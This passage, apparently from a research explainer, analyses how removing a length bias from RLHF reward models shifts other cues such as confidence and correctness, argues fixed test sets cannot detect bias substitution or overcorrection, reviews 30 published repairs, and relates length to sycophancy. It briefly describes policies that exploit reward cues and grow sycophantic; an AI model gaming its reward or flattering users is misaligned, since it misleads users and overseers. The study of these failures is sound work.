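(its own weight + the sum of each other weight × that property's correlation with it) / β

With β = 1, the shifts are as follows:

| | Original reward model | Length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = +0.8 | −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 |
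| Confidence | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Correctness | 1 + 0.3 = +1.3 | +1.0 |

The original reward for length held confidence down, because long answers tend to contain hedges. Removing that reward doubles the rise in confidence. It also lowers correctness, because longer answers were right more often.

In general, removing a weight of a on length changes the average of any other property by −ρa/β, where ρ is that property's correlation with length in the starting policy's responses. If longer answers had been more confident, the same repair would have reduced confidence.

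### Outcomes that a fixed test can't tell apart

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by two changes in the trained policy: the change in true quality, and the change in any spurious cue other than the one removed. The next table applies the repair above to five starting policies, which differ only in how length correlates with the other two properties:

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
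|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Silent non-op (no effect) |

Bias substitution also includes cases where another cue changes while quality stays the same. Another label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies when the outcome depends on which responses the developer used to fit the repair.

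The first four rows restate, with slightly different numbers, the team's proof that no score on a fixed test set can tell these outcomes apart. The reward model, the repair and the test responses are the same in every row, so accuracy, win rate, the correlation between score and length, and any comparison with the true quality of the test responses are also the same. Only the starting policy differs, and the test set contains no information about it. Adding test responses or measuring more cues on them doesn't change this.

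The proof assumes that training reaches the optimum for its β, that scores are bounded, and that each cue can vary while the others stay fixed. Normal distributions and linear scores simplify the algebra, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

A more important condition is that the test responses don't come from the starting policy. If they do and β is known, an analyst can estimate what the trained policy would write by weighting each response by e^(score/β). This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

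Fixed tests can still be useful predictors, even though the theorem means that a good test score can't guarantee a good outcome. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance under best-of-n selection and 0.61 with performance after reinforcement learning.

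A second theorem states that it is sufficient to measure true quality and the average of every spurious cue on responses from the policies trained before and after the repair. This follows almost directly from the definitions but is hard to apply in practice. Nobody observes true quality, and a poor substitute can hide a loss. In the GRPO experiment, measuring only MMLU would have shown no harm. The list of cues is also never complete, so a test can establish at most that none of the measured cues changed.

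If a repair overcorrects, the developer can find out why by removing only part of the cue and training again. If a partial repair produces a better policy than the original reward model did, the full repair was too strong. If no partial repair does, the cue probably carried useful information. In the overcorrection row above, correctness falls in proportion to the strength of the repair, so a partial repair would not help.

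### What published repairs have measured

Some failures appear even in best-of-n selection, which requires no training. Length calibration nearly removed the pooled correlation between score and length, but Lamparth and colleagues report that the chat answers chosen afterwards were worse for two of the five reward models (win rates of 48.7% for AllenAI's model and 48.2% for Skywork's larger Qwen model) and slightly better for two others. In maths, the accuracy of the answers chosen by AllenAI's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

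Calibration overcorrected for length in chat, as the previous section described, but in maths it left all five models favouring longer answers. So a single correction fitted to pooled responses can overcorrect on some kinds of prompt and undercorrect on others. The team didn't measure other cues in this test, so the two losses in chat could come from either bias substitution or overcorrection.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published repairs and found none that reports enough to establish success:

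| Evidence about the trained or selected policy | Repairs |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other spurious cues were not fully tracked | 12 |
| The repair's effect on quality was not measured or not isolated | 13 |

None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's responses. Many of these repairs may still work well, since a missing measurement is not evidence of failure. The first group includes nulling because it made one of five reward models choose worse answers. Three of the review's five authors helped to develop nulling.

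Balancing length in the preference data is another of the five. In one re-evaluation, a GPT-4o judge preferred the resulting policy in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 45%. As in the GRPO experiment, the repair made responses much shorter than they were before reinforcement learning, cutting them from 198 tokens to 125.

Two of the other repairs in the previous section, Li and colleagues' penalty and Ng and colleagues' method, are in the group of 13. *SteerRM* is not in the review, but its main test, RM-Bench, is also a fixed set of responses.

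### Length and sycophancy

A length repair may also change how sycophantic a policy is, but the evidence is mixed on whether sycophancy would rise or fall. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning greatly increased sycophancy in one task and response length in another. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the same study found that a policy trained to exploit one of these cues also used the other more. If the two rise together, discouraging length might also reduce sycophancy.

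Other evidence links sycophancy to shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 125 characters shorter (95% confidence interval 109 to 140), or about 20 words, after controlling for the model and the post. Perhaps telling people they were wrong takes more explanation. In another study they cite, training language models to sound warmer made them more sycophantic and their answers shorter.

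The link between sycophancy and response length depends on how researchers measure sycophancy. The r/AITA data also include a separate verdict from each model on whether the poster was at fault. Verdicts that sided with the poster were not clearly associated with the length of the full response (−15 characters, with an interval from −30 to 0.3). This measure and the other measure of sycophancy agreed on only 72% of responses.

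These are observed associations, so they don't establish that a length penalty would make a policy endorse users more often. The GRPO experiment found no clear change in sycophancy, which it measured by whether the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. A policy could keep its correct answers and still endorse bad behaviour more often, so a test of a length repair should measure both.

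### A test for two reward models that disagree

If a cue explains why reward models P and Q disagree, removing it from both should bring the policies they produce closer together. Correlated cues can prevent this. Let P be the reward model in the example above, and let Q give length a weight of 0, confidence 0.5 and correctness 1. Removing length doesn't change Q, so the policies' averages shift as follows:

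| | Policy from P | Policy from repaired P | Policy from Q, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.05 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Correctness | +1.3 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The repair brings the policies closer in length but creates a difference in confidence that wasn't there before. They also become equally correct, but only because P's policy gets worse. Similar policies are therefore not enough, and a fuller test has five steps:

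1. Choose at least two starting policies from different model families, because the outcome can depend on the starting policy.
2. Optimise each one against P, Q, repaired P and repaired Q. With two starting policies and four seeds, this takes 32 training runs. Best-of-n selection is a cheaper first check, because all four reward models can score the same responses.
3. Report the spread of each reward model's margins before and after the repair. If a repair halves every margin, training with the same β has the same effect as doubling β with the original margins. Rescaling the repaired scores to their original spread separates this effect from the removal of the cue.
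4. Measure length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness in each policy's responses to new prompts. Correctness needs a standard other than the reward model, and should include free-form questions.
5. Compare the gap between P's and Q's policies before and after the repair. Policies trained on the same reward model with different seeds show how large a gap chance alone produces.

The repair has worked if the gap shrinks by more than chance would explain, correctness doesn't fall and the other cues stay roughly the same. The measurements are worth repeating at several stages of training, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings diverge as training continues. Tracking many cues also raises the risk of false alarms. With ten independent cues and a 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to change when none has.

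Researchers have tried only parts of this test. Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with and without a length penalty and tracked all four properties, but they used one reward model and one starting policy. In their best-of-n test, they covered five reward models and two repairs, but again used one starting policy and did not track confidence or sycophancy. They recommend using several starting policies and reporting the spread of scores when testing a single reward model before and after a repair. Comparing the policies of two disagreeing reward models goes beyond their recommendations, and no published study appears to have tried it.

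A first check could be to count how often two reward models choose the same response with and without nulling. This would require no new training and could use the 64 responses per prompt from the best-of-n test by Lamparth and colleagues, which five reward models have already scored both ways.
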